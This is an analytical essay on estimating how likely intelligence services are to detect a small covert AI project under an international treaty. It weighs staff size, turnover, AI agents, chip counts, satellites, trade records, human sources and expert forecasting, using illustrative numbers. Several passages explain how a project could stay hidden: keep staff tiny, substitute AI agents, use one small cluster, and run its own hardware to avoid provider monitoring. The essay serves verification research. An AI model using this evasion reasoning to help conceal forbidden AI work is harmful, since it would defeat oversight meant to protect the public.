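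This also shows why an exponent estimated from large programmes can mislead. In the example, cutting the staff from 5,000 to 2,500 lowers the hazard from 7% to 4%, which suggests an exponent of about 0.8. Using 0.8 for thirty people would give a five-year chance of detection of only 0.6%, about a ninth of the correct figure. The fixed part of the hazard is hard to estimate from programmes with thousands of staff, because at that size the staff contribute most of the risk.

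**Vetting.** A small project can choose its people more carefully, which lowers the risk per person. If careful selection halved that risk for the thirty-person team, it would have the same effect as raising the exponent from 1 to about 1.14. The Manhattan Project couldn't be as selective, because it needed the world's best scientists and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. Top AI researchers are scarce too. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Loyalty checks are also imperfect. In 1949 a Navy laboratory's commander recommended removing Seborer as a security risk, but the laboratory decided the next year to keep him, and nobody at the time suspected him of espionage.

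Large programmes can compartmentalise the work so that most staff never learn its purpose, as Biopreparat did. In a team of thirty, nearly everyone has to understand the project. The larger illustrative programme has 167 times as many staff as the smaller one, but the number of people who could usefully describe the work may differ by much less. This lowers the exponent, and the contrast between Los Alamos and the factories suggests that the effect can be large.

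Each member of staff has relatives and friends who may notice something. Fuchs's sister helped him contact his Soviet courier several times, and relatives also helped Greenglass and Seborer. If the number of relatives rises in proportion to the staff, they increase the risk per person without changing the exponent. The number of suppliers rises more slowly than the staff, because even a tiny project needs premises, electricity and somebody to process the payroll. Few of these outsiders would know what they had seen. As Hagen points out, nobody knows how many secrets people tell relatives and lovers, and many of those secrets probably go no further.

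To encourage whistleblowers, Scher suggests copying the US securities regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, protects them from retaliation, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The payouts show that rewards on this scale are administratively possible, but an analyst can't turn the total paid into a leak rate without knowing what share of wrongdoing the scheme uncovers and how many informants would have come forward without payment.

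Rewards would mainly raise the risk per person. A tenfold increase in that risk would raise the thirty-person project's five-year chance of detection from 0.2% to 2.1% with an exponent of 1. In the example with a fixed 1%, the chance would rise only from 5% to 7%, unless the reward also tempted officials in the ministry. Rewards would also be harder to use against a secret state project than against a company. No fine would be available to pay the informant, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Anonymity would also protect an informant less in a team of thirty, because the project's security officers would have few people to suspect.

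### Turnover and duration

Staff size on a given day understates how many people know the secret, because those who leave still remember it. Wellerstein's total of 485,000 workers for the Manhattan Project is nearly four times its peak staff. Turnover averaged 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, and 6.6% a month among those who ran the plants at Oak Ridge.

A research team would presumably lose people much more slowly. Suppose that six members of a thirty-person team, or 20%, leave each year and the project replaces them. By the end of the fifth year, sixty people have known the secret. Current staff account for 150 person-years and former staff for another 75. If former staff are as likely to talk as current staff, and the exponent is 1, turnover raises the accumulated hazard by half.

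Former staff could be more dangerous to the project than that, because they are harder to supervise and may hold a grudge. At Oak Ridge's plants, over 40% of those who left had been fired. But they could also be less dangerous, because their knowledge goes out of date and a service may have trouble confirming that work they left three years ago is still going on.

The lower the exponent, the more an estimate depends on how long the project takes, and the less an error in the staff figure matters. For example, thirty people working for five years and fifteen people working for ten years both amount to 150 person-years. With the illustrative hazard and an exponent of 1, both projects have a 0.2% chance of detection. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance is 2.7% for the five-year project and 3.8% for the ten-year project. With an exponent of 0, the chances are 30% and 50%, respectively.

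### When AI agents do much of the research

In past programmes, the number of staff measured both how much work a project could do and how many people knew about it. With AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, a project can do more work without more people knowing about it. Scher reported in 2026 that leading AI companies were working to automate the jobs of their engineers and researchers, though humans remained important. He expects the balance between human and AI work to shift substantially within several years, and thinks AI might do most or even all AI research by the time an international agreement takes effect. He adds that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware.

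For the insider hazard, N should therefore count everyone who knows about the project, regardless of how much of the work they do. A project with five people and a thousand AI agents has an N of five, because the agents add no relatives, no former employees and nobody for a foreign service to recruit. If AI agents replaced 25 members of the thirty-person team, the illustrative five-year chance of detection would fall from 0.2% to 0.04% with an exponent of 1, and from 2.7% to 1.1% with an exponent of 0.5. In the example with a fixed 1% a year, it would stay at about 5%, because the staff added almost nothing to it in the first place.

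Agents might also shorten the project. If thirty people with agents finished in two years instead of five, the chance of detection in the fixed-risk example would fall from 5% to 2%. Once a team is very small, finishing sooner can therefore lower the estimate more than cutting staff further. This seriously complicates forecasting, because a duration based on how fast people work today could be several times too long.

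Automation could also create new evidence. Agents produce written instructions, code and logs, which a hacker or a disloyal employee could copy. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable state hacking organisations have more than 1,000 staff and can combine break-ins with recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. Such an organisation would still need a reason to target the project. If the project rented its agents from a commercial provider, the provider might notice the forbidden research. Scher lists this kind of monitoring as a possible check, and observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. The project could avoid the provider by running agents on its own machines, but it would need enough chips.

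## Adjusting for a project with few chips

The research needs chips whether people or AI agents do it, and chips require money, electricity and a building. The table below gives rough figures, assuming each H100 costs $30,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Power | Roughly the electricity use of |
|---|---|---|---|
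| 8 | $240,000 | 11 kW | A home charger for an electric car |
| 100 | $3 million | 140 kW | A supermarket |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 1.4 MW | A large hospital |
| 70,000 | $2.1 billion | 100 MW | 80,000 American homes |
| 1,500,000 | $45 billion | 2,100 MW | The output of two large nuclear reactors |

Scher's description of a cluster of about 8 H100-equivalents as "effectively undetectable" applies only to the hardware. The people who use it can still reveal themselves. About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied used less hardware than this, but eight isn't a measured threshold for detection. A cluster of 20 or 100 chips may be nearly as hard to find.

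### What each channel can still pick up

Epoch AI uses satellite images to map large data centres. Free, low-resolution images show when land clearing begins and when buildings get their roofs. In images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the cooling units and the fans on each one, then use the count to estimate how much power the computers draw. A hundred chips in an existing building require no land clearing or new roof, and their cooling equipment could look like an ordinary office's.

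Even searches for lawful data centres miss some. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many data centres are smaller than 100 megawatts. A 100-chip cluster uses about 1/700 of that power. Epoch AI also cautions that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it. Intelligence agencies have sharper satellite images, but these don't help much if the building looks ordinary from outside. For a low-infrastructure project, an analyst can reasonably put the chance of detection by satellite close to zero.

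Trade records are also less likely to reveal a small project. A $45 billion chip order would be impossible to miss, but universities and medium-sized companies can have lawful reasons to spend $3 million. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes a system modelled on anti-money-laundering (AML) efforts, which would combine scattered records and might expose rogue data centres and hidden training runs. It mentions a group in Ukraine that built a tool to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. Such an estimate could reveal that thousands of chips were missing, but a hundred missing chips would fall within its margin of error.

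Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring, which should work best against people a service already suspects. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, so it presumably doesn't think the existing means are adequate, even for large clusters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt, is more optimistic about finding projects that spread their training over many sites. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that several methods together make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. MIRI and Scher can both be right. Suppose each site has an independent 1% chance of discovery. Inspectors would then have a 99.996% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sites, but only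 a 1% chance of finding a project with a single site. A single-site project also has no training traffic between sites to monitor.

Publications mostly expose people who aren't trying to hide. Scher points out that the IAEA already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and thinks inspectors could easily do the same for AI. Private notes could reveal more, because researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, but inspectors need a warrant or an informant to read them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in a member state at short notice, and the state can't refuse, but nobody has ever used this power. An analyst who counts on inspections therefore has to estimate how likely one is, as well as what inspectors would find.

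A small project may also grow. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in larger ones, so researchers who want to confirm an idea need more compute and become easier to detect. For example, a project might use 8 chips for three years, at a hazard rate of 2% a year, and then 2,000 chips for six months, at a rate of 20% a year. The accumulated hazard would be 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, which gives a 15% chance of detection. If the project had kept to 8 chips throughout, the chance would be 7%.

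### How much compute a state could hide

Estimates of hidden compute usually concern much larger projects. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *Plan A* set out the research the group still wanted on its proposed deal between the United States and China. A reader's comment below the post quotes the group's supplement on covert projects, which considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. The group estimates that if China diverts the chips competently and the United States enforces the plan competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for detection, according to a reply to another comment.

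Like the National Research Council's figures for hidden nuclear stockpiles, this is an estimate of how much could go missing before anyone was sure, not of the chance of detecting the project that uses the chips. American agencies might have ambiguous evidence of the diversion from the start, or find the project once it was running. The AI Futures Project calls the modelling its current best guess and says that team members had different intuitions and are still very uncertain.

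If 1.5 million H100-equivalents is at most 1.4% of the total, the world must have at least 107 million when the deal begins. The bottom of the interval, 0.1%, is then at least 107,000. That is over a thousand times the size of a 100-chip project, and the median is 15,000 times its size. To notice that 100 chips were missing, inspectors would have to count the world's stock to within one part in a million. An audit that accounted for 99.9% of all chips would therefore be very effective against large projects, but would provide almost no evidence about whether a low-infrastructure project existed.

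Small projects matter less if compute determines how fast they advance. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

If that relationship holds, a project with fewer chips takes longer, which gives foreign services more time to find it. Cutting the chips by a factor of ten lowers the chance of detection before the project finishes only if the hazard rate falls by more than a factor of six. If the hazard rate grows as the number of chips to some power, as it might with staff, that exponent must exceed log 6 ÷ log 10, or 0.78, for the cut to lower the chance of detection. The group's interval corresponds to break-even exponents from 0.54 to 0.90.

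For example, a project with 1,000 chips might need two years and have a hazard rate of 10% a year, giving an 18% chance of detection before it finishes. With 100 chips, it would need twelve years. If the exponent is 0.5, the hazard rate falls to 3.2% a year, but the chance of detection rises to 32%.

The slowdown estimate comes from the group's modelling of an intelligence explosion, and it may not apply to a new kind of algorithm such as the one Byrnes expects. Readers of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that describes the plan, disagreed about how likely such an algorithm was. One thought that if researchers discovered it while American and Chinese officials were constantly present in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of it, and either could then run it without the other knowing.

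### Human sources when AI is everywhere

A project with few chips has little hardware to find, so much of the estimate depends on people. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more important to intelligence services as AI spreads. Mulligan is a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs foreign agents), and the article appeared in the CIA's journal.

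The first argument is that AI makes technical collection, such as the analysis of satellite images, cheap enough for everyone, so being good at it gives a service less of an advantage over its rivals. Some information, such as leaders' intentions and files on computers with no network connection, will still be available only from people. A small AI cluster could easily lack a network connection too.

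Mulligan also expects AI to flood electronic channels with convincing fakes. A government might generate ten false phone calls for every real one of interest to a foreign service. Intercepting the calls would then be useless, or worse, unless a human agent could tell the service which ones were real. If AI makes electronic messages easier to forge or decrypt, agents and case officers can go back to meeting in person or leaving packages at agreed places.

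Mulligan's argument is about the relative value of human intelligence, so it doesn't imply that the chance of detection will rise. He notes that it would hold even if the total amount of human intelligence fell. Suppose that satellites have a 10% chance of finding a large project and human sources have an independent 6% chance, for a combined 15%. If a smaller project reduces these chances to zero and 5%, human sources provide all the evidence, but the combined chance has dropped by two-thirds.

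Several of the developments that Mulligan describes would make recruiting and running agents harder. Cameras, facial recognition and small drones could let a security service follow every suspected case officer and search years of recordings for suspicious patterns. No system can tell which of the many people who drop a paper cup in the street is leaving a message in it, but a service can investigate every cup that a known intelligence officer drops. Language models also help people invent secrets to sell, along with a plausible career history and forged documents, so a genuine tip about a hidden AI project would need more checking before anyone believed it.

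Other points in the article suggest better odds. Many people who work on AI are conflicted about it, and Mulligan thinks that some who would ignore an appeal to patriotism might respond to one about the dangers of the technology. At present, though, an officer who has not been specifically asked for information on AI might not recognise its value when a source mentions it. Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all case officers. The article contains no data on how often services recruit AI researchers, so an analyst can use it to justify widening the range for human sources, but not moving it up or down.

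### Combining the channels

Suppose that an analyst has settled on the following chances of detecting a small covert project within four years: 5% through human sources, 4% through intercepted communications, 3% through trade and financial records, and 2% through publications. These figures are illustrative, and satellites get zero. If the channels are independent, the project stays hidden only if all four fail:

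P = 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 13.3%

This matches the 13% from counting the Biopreparat, Iraqi and Syrian detections, but that doesn't confirm the estimate, because the inputs are invented.

The combined chance of detection is between 5% and 14%, whether or not the channels are independent. The upper limit is the sum of the four chances, and is reached if no two channels could ever detect the same project. The lower limit is the largest of the four, and is reached if human sources detect every project that any other channel detects. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence may overstate the chance by a factor of nearly three, but can understate it only slightly.

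The estimate is more likely to overstate the chance of detection than to understate it, because one channel often leads to another. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a cycle in which AI sifts open sources for important issues and human sources then investigate those issues further. If the open sources contain nothing about a small project, nobody asks the human sources to look for it.

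A simple model of this makes all the channels depend on whether the service is paying attention to the right country or organisation. In the table, each channel keeps its overall chance of success of 5%, 4%, 3% or 2%, but can succeed only when the service is paying attention. For example, if the chance of attention is 10%, human sources succeed in 50% of the cases where the service is paying attention, which gives an overall chance of 5%. When the service is paying attention, the channels succeed or fail independently.

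| Chance that the service is paying attention | Chances of the four channels if it is | At least one succeeds | At least two succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 20%, 16%, 12%, 8% | 11.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The last column matters because one piece of evidence may not be enough for 90% confidence. If the four figures are chances of obtaining some evidence, and the service needs two channels to agree, the chance of detection is only 0.7% when the channels are independent. If the channels instead all depend on whether the service is paying attention, it is less likely to learn anything, but more likely to corroborate what it does learn. Before combining the figures, the analyst therefore has to decide whether each is the chance of a hint or of a confirmed finding.

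### A model of the race between hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, takes a different approach and derives the chance of detection from a single balance between technologies. P is a score for technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret, and D is a score for technologies that help others notice. The Relative Advantage Index, or RAI, is P − D, so a positive value favours concealment. An S-shaped logistic curve converts the index into a probability:

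Pr(detection) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) ÷ (1 + exp(κ × RAI + θ))

| Parameter | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| P at the start | 20 | Concealment technology in 2025 |
| D at the start | 50 | Detection technology in 2025, with gains of 5 in year three and 4 in year seven |
| g | 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 a year | Growth of P, with an initial doubling time of about 36, 25 or 7 months |
| P_max | 120 | The ceiling that P approaches |
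| κ | 0.4 | The steepness of the curve |
| θ | 0 | The position of the curve, which a positive value shifts in favour of concealment |
| π₀ | 10% | The lowest possible chance of detection |
| λ₀ | 0.05 a year | How often states start secret weapons programmes |
| η | 3 | How much that rate can rise when concealment is easy (here, to four times λ₀) |
| τ | 40 | The RAI at which half of the rise has happened |
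| β | 0.10 | How sharply the rate rises around τ |

The last four parameters affect how many programmes begin, and the article combines them with the detection curve to estimate how many go undetected in ten years. With λ₀ constant, the estimate is 0.17 programmes for the slowest growth of P and 0.40 for the fastest. These are expected numbers worldwide, so an analyst can't read them as one project's chance of escaping detection. One of the article's arguments for λ₀ relies on a count of programmes that outsiders have discovered since 1991, which omits any that nobody found.

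Allison and Herzog set θ to zero so that detection has a 50% chance when the two sides are level (an RAI of 0). This holds in the first version of their formula, which has no minimum chance of detection. With the 10% minimum, the chance at an RAI of 0 is 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 2, or 55%, and it falls to 50% at an RAI of about 0.56. The first version has a sign error that makes detection more likely as concealment improves. The later version, shown here, corrects the sign and fits the published results.

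A bigger problem is the steepness. Allison and Herzog chose κ to match the IAEA's 90% target, but the full formula gives these chances:

| RAI | −30 (the 2025 value) | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | Over 99.99% | 98% | 89% | 55% | 21% | 12% | 10% |

The model gives a 90% chance of detection when the detectors lead by about 5 points, but the article puts their lead at 30. The model therefore makes detection almost certain in 2025, which fits the Iranian and Iraqi audits even less well than 90% would. To get 90% at an RAI of −30, κ would have to be about 0.07. The curve would then be much flatter, and the chance of detection when concealment leads by 30 points would be 20% instead of 10%.

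Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction, and none of the curve's parameters comes from a record of detected and undetected programmes. The points have no measurable unit. The formula assumes that only the difference between the scores matters, so 90 against 60 is the same as 40 against 10. It gives every programme in a given year the same chance of detection, regardless of its staff or size. Allison and Herzog say that finding the true value of θ would be a valuable contribution.

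An analyst applying the model to a low-infrastructure AI project would presumably choose a large positive RAI, because the project needs so little equipment. The curve is almost flat there, so the estimate would be close to 10% whatever the exact scores. But Allison and Herzog chose 10% as the minimum, reasoning that monitoring always has some chance of success. They consider it arguably pessimistic for nuclear programmes, which need special materials and plants.

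They also claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected programmes if P grew very fast. By their formula, the number would fall by only about 6%, because the share of programmes that escape detection at the minimum would drop from 90% to 85%.

The model also assigns each programme a single probability of detection, regardless of how long the project lasts. If the 10% covers a whole five-year project, the hazard rate is 2.1% a year, but if it applies to each year separately, the chance of detection within five years is 41%.

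## Using expert judgement and checking it

The base rate, the scaling exponent and the chance of success for each detection channel depend on numbers that aren't in any dataset. People inside intelligence agencies may know some of these numbers but can't publish them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of enforcing AI agreements, concludes that the smallest hidden data centre that intelligence services could find depends on what agencies can achieve with all their methods combined, which is hard to estimate from public information. An analyst therefore has to ask experts to estimate the missing numbers and decide how far to trust those estimates.

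### Asking for the numbers

Many structured methods for collecting expert judgement resemble the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War. In Delphi, experts answer privately, learn each other's reasons, and answer again.

The analyst first breaks the question into parts, because two experts can give the same overall chance of detection for opposite reasons. One may think a service has a 10% chance of paying attention to the right organisation and, if it does, a 50% chance of finding the project. The other may put these chances at 50% and 10%. Both estimates imply a 5% chance of detection. The analyst should calculate each expert's overall estimate before combining them, because averaging the inputs first gives 30% for each part and so 9% for detection, which neither expert believes.

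Each expert gives a best estimate and an 80% range, which should contain the true value eight times out of ten. The first answers are private because discussion can make like-minded groups more extreme, and members may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. But *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites research showing that groups can reduce individual biases, particularly if their members hold diverse views. A panel on secret AI projects might therefore include a former case officer, an AI researcher, a nuclear inspector and a historian of espionage.

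Suppose five experts estimate the annual hazard from human sources for the thirty-person state project. With invented answers:

| Expert | First estimate | 80% range | After discussion | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.02–0.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| B | 0.5% | 0.1–2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| C | 1% | 0.3–3% | 1% | 3.9% |
| D | 2% | 0.5–6% | 2% | 7.7% |
| E | 8% | 2–20% | 5% | 18.1% |

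The median of the last column is 3.9% and the average is 6.6%. Expert E's estimate accounts for more than half of the average. If E knows something about penetrated ministries that the others can't rule out, the average is better than the median because it gives that possibility some weight. If E was thinking of a programme with thousands of staff, the analyst should correct the misunderstanding and ask again. Either way, the final report should include the spread from 1% to 18%, because a single combined figure would hide it.

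Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that training and teamwork improve accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.189, while groups whose members had taken a one-hour course averaged 0.136. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the course from that of working together.

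The project won the tournament by giving more weight to forecasters with better records and then moving the combined forecast further from 50%. Both steps are hard to justify for secret AI projects, because no expert has a record of estimating how often intelligence services detect them.

### The record on nuclear weapons

The nearest substitute is the accuracy of past intelligence on nuclear programmes. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, used government archives to compare American, British, West German and East German assessments from the Cold War. Bollfrass reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services got half of theirs wrong. From the 1960s on, underestimates of a country's progress were ten times as common as overestimates.

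Assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and for those that relied heavily on imports. A service can only misjudge the progress of a programme it knows about, so this doesn't show that a small AI project would be easy to find. Bollfrass also found that intelligence tended to be better where international inspections were stricter, even if inspectors were only checking the accounts of open sites. This is a modest reason to expect better estimates under an AI treaty that includes inspections.

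Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. The study's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* gives the accuracy for each year, which rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. By its counts, always predicting that a country would not seek the bomb would have been right about 63% of the time, so the analysts did moderately better than this very simple rule. Another fifth of the judgements used words like "could" or "might" and were too vague to score.

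Miller concludes that analysts improved by learning from their early failures. New satellites are a less convincing explanation, since they mostly photographed countries other than those for which the estimates improved. Analysts judged two of the satellites' targets both before and after 1958, and their accuracy rose for China but fell for Israel. Analysts could learn because they found out within a few years that their predictions about countries such as Canada and Italy were wrong. People who estimate the chance of finding secret AI projects will get much less feedback.

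Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reached a less favourable conclusion in *Misunderestimation* (2006), which examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. Overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, puts the overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

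Montgomery and Mount's findings probably conflict with Bollfrass's partly because the studies counted different things. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, which presumably include many correct judgements that a country was far from having a bomb. Montgomery and Mount scored countries, and only those that had apparently tried to get a bomb. Verdicts on old estimates can also change. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had stepped up its uranium enrichment, months before the country displayed its centrifuge hall.

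Montgomery and Mount blamed policy for most of the errors. According to Koch, the warnings about North Korea became more ominous as American policy towards it hardened. Policy could bias estimates about AI in the same way, because a government has a reason to prefer a high estimate of the chance of detection if it wants a treaty and a low one if it wants to stay out. Montgomery recommends separating intelligence work from policy. An analyst choosing a panel can at least avoid people whose jobs depend on the answer.

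### Projects that nobody asked about

None of these scores measures the chance of finding an unknown project. Intelligence services write estimates about countries that somebody has asked about, so a programme that nobody suspects produces no estimate and no recorded error. Suppose a service writes 100 estimates about ten countries that it watches and gets 95 right, while two countries that it ignores run secret programmes. The service would score 95% without having found either programme.

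Miller's sample mostly covers familiar countries. West Germany and Japan, both American allies, account for 40 of the 199 judgements. Judgements about a country can be accurate even when detection is late. American judgements about Israel were correct 82% of the time, despite the late discovery of Dimona. Once services knew about the site, they could judge it fairly well. A British assessment from September 1961, which the Wilson Center reproduces, correctly inferred that the site's purpose was partly military.

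The appendix to Miller's study also suggests that paying more attention to a country may improve analysts' accuracy. For countries that American intelligence had identified as targets in 1958, accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points between the late 1950s and the 1960s, after adjusting for differences between countries. For the others it rose by about 14 points, which could be chance. But analysts had judged the target countries very badly at first, so there was also more room for improvement there.

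An analyst can therefore use these records when estimating the later stages of detection. They support the view that American or British intelligence, given good evidence about a project, would probably interpret it correctly. But they provide almost no evidence about how likely a service is to collect anything on a project it isn't looking for.

### Overconfidence and how to reduce it

Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials gave 63,130 answers, and their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, was poor. Here are some of the results beside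 those of other groups:

| Who made the judgement | Stated probability | How often it was true |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 90% | 57% |
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 10% | 32% |
| Officials in Friedman's survey | "Almost certain" | 68% |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 95% | About 85% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | 100% | 43% |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | 100% | 94% |

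The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman wrote 280 questions in two opposite versions and randomly assigned which version each official saw. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across all the questions they came to 110%.

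An analyst can use this test by asking half the panel for the chance that a service finds the project by the deadline, and the other half for the chance that it doesn't. If the average answers are 30% and 80%, they sum to 110%, so dividing both by 1.1 gives 27% and 73%.

Brief training helped. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained officials still did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

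These were quick survey answers, and finished intelligence reports may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply the same correction to every expert.

Friedman advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and an unlikely one as closer to 40% than 10%. This makes sense for a survey in which true and false statements were both common, but it would work badly for hazard rates, because an expert who puts the annual hazard at 1% has no reason to raise it to 40%. It's safer to widen the expert's range and move an extreme estimate part of the way towards the historical rate.

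The analyst can use test questions with known answers to judge how much to widen an expert's ranges. For example, the analyst might ask the expert for 80% ranges for how long foreign governments took to confirm each of ten little-known weapons programmes. If only five of the ranges contain the true answer, the expert's other ranges are probably too narrow as well.

### Numbers or words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

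Friedman and colleagues tested how much information such phrases lose, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its category on a verbal scale and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Scale | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, as with "we judge" | 31% | 562% |
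| Three levels of confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40% |
| The official US scale of 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters each year. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero.

Vague words would be a particular problem for small projects. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0% to 14%, so five-year detection chances of 0.2% and 9% would get the same label. Those are the results for the illustrative thirty-person project with scaling exponents of 1 and 0.25, respectively.

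The evidence for precision is weaker for probabilities this small, however. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts reduced accuracy on average but slightly improved it on the median question. For superforecasters, rounding reduced accuracy by both measures. The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and all concerned questions that somebody could eventually settle. Experts should give numbers, but nobody should put much weight on a difference between 0.2% and 0.4%.

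### AI forecasters

By 2026 an analyst could ask AI systems the same questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters (bots). The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Over the summer they led by 0.26 points, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

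Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar results on another test, although the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, which forecasters can use as a guide. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. No market prices the chance of finding a particular secret AI project, so forecasters estimating it lack that guide.

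An analyst can feasibly request AI forecasts of each input under hundreds of different assumptions. But Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else were true. The template for a detection estimate is a conditional question because it starts by supposing that a project exists.

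Top forecasters, both human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI solved one. The staff, chips and time a secret project needs depend on that progress.

Neither people nor AI systems can build a track record of forecasting secrets that never come out. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 countries will run a secret AI project in the next five years. Ten countries do, but the public learns of only two. A forecaster who said 10% for every country matched the true rate and gets a Brier score of 0.026. One who said 2% gets a better, lower score of 0.020, because the scorers count the eight countries with hidden projects as having none. Forecasters who learn from such scores will get better at predicting which projects become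 public, rather than which exist.

Causal questions have a similar problem. For these, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. An exercise with a harmless hidden project would similarly let researchers know whether the project was detected.

### Exercises with hidden projects

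The United States has run at least one exercise of this kind. In 1999 the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, set up a small germ plant in a disused building at the Nevada Test Site. The plant used ordinary commercial equipment and made only a harmless bacterium. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) puts the cost at $1.6 million.

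The agency wanted to know whether such a small plant would give off signs that intelligence sensors could recognise. According to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Project BACUS Facility at Dugway Has Both Fermentation and Weaponization Capabilities* (2011), it did not. The agency concluded that finding a secret plant of this kind would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, even with "national technical means", a term that includes spy satellites. This supports estimating a near-zero chance that satellites would detect a small AI project. But it was a single exercise, and because it tested sensors, it provides no figure for the chance of detection by human sources.

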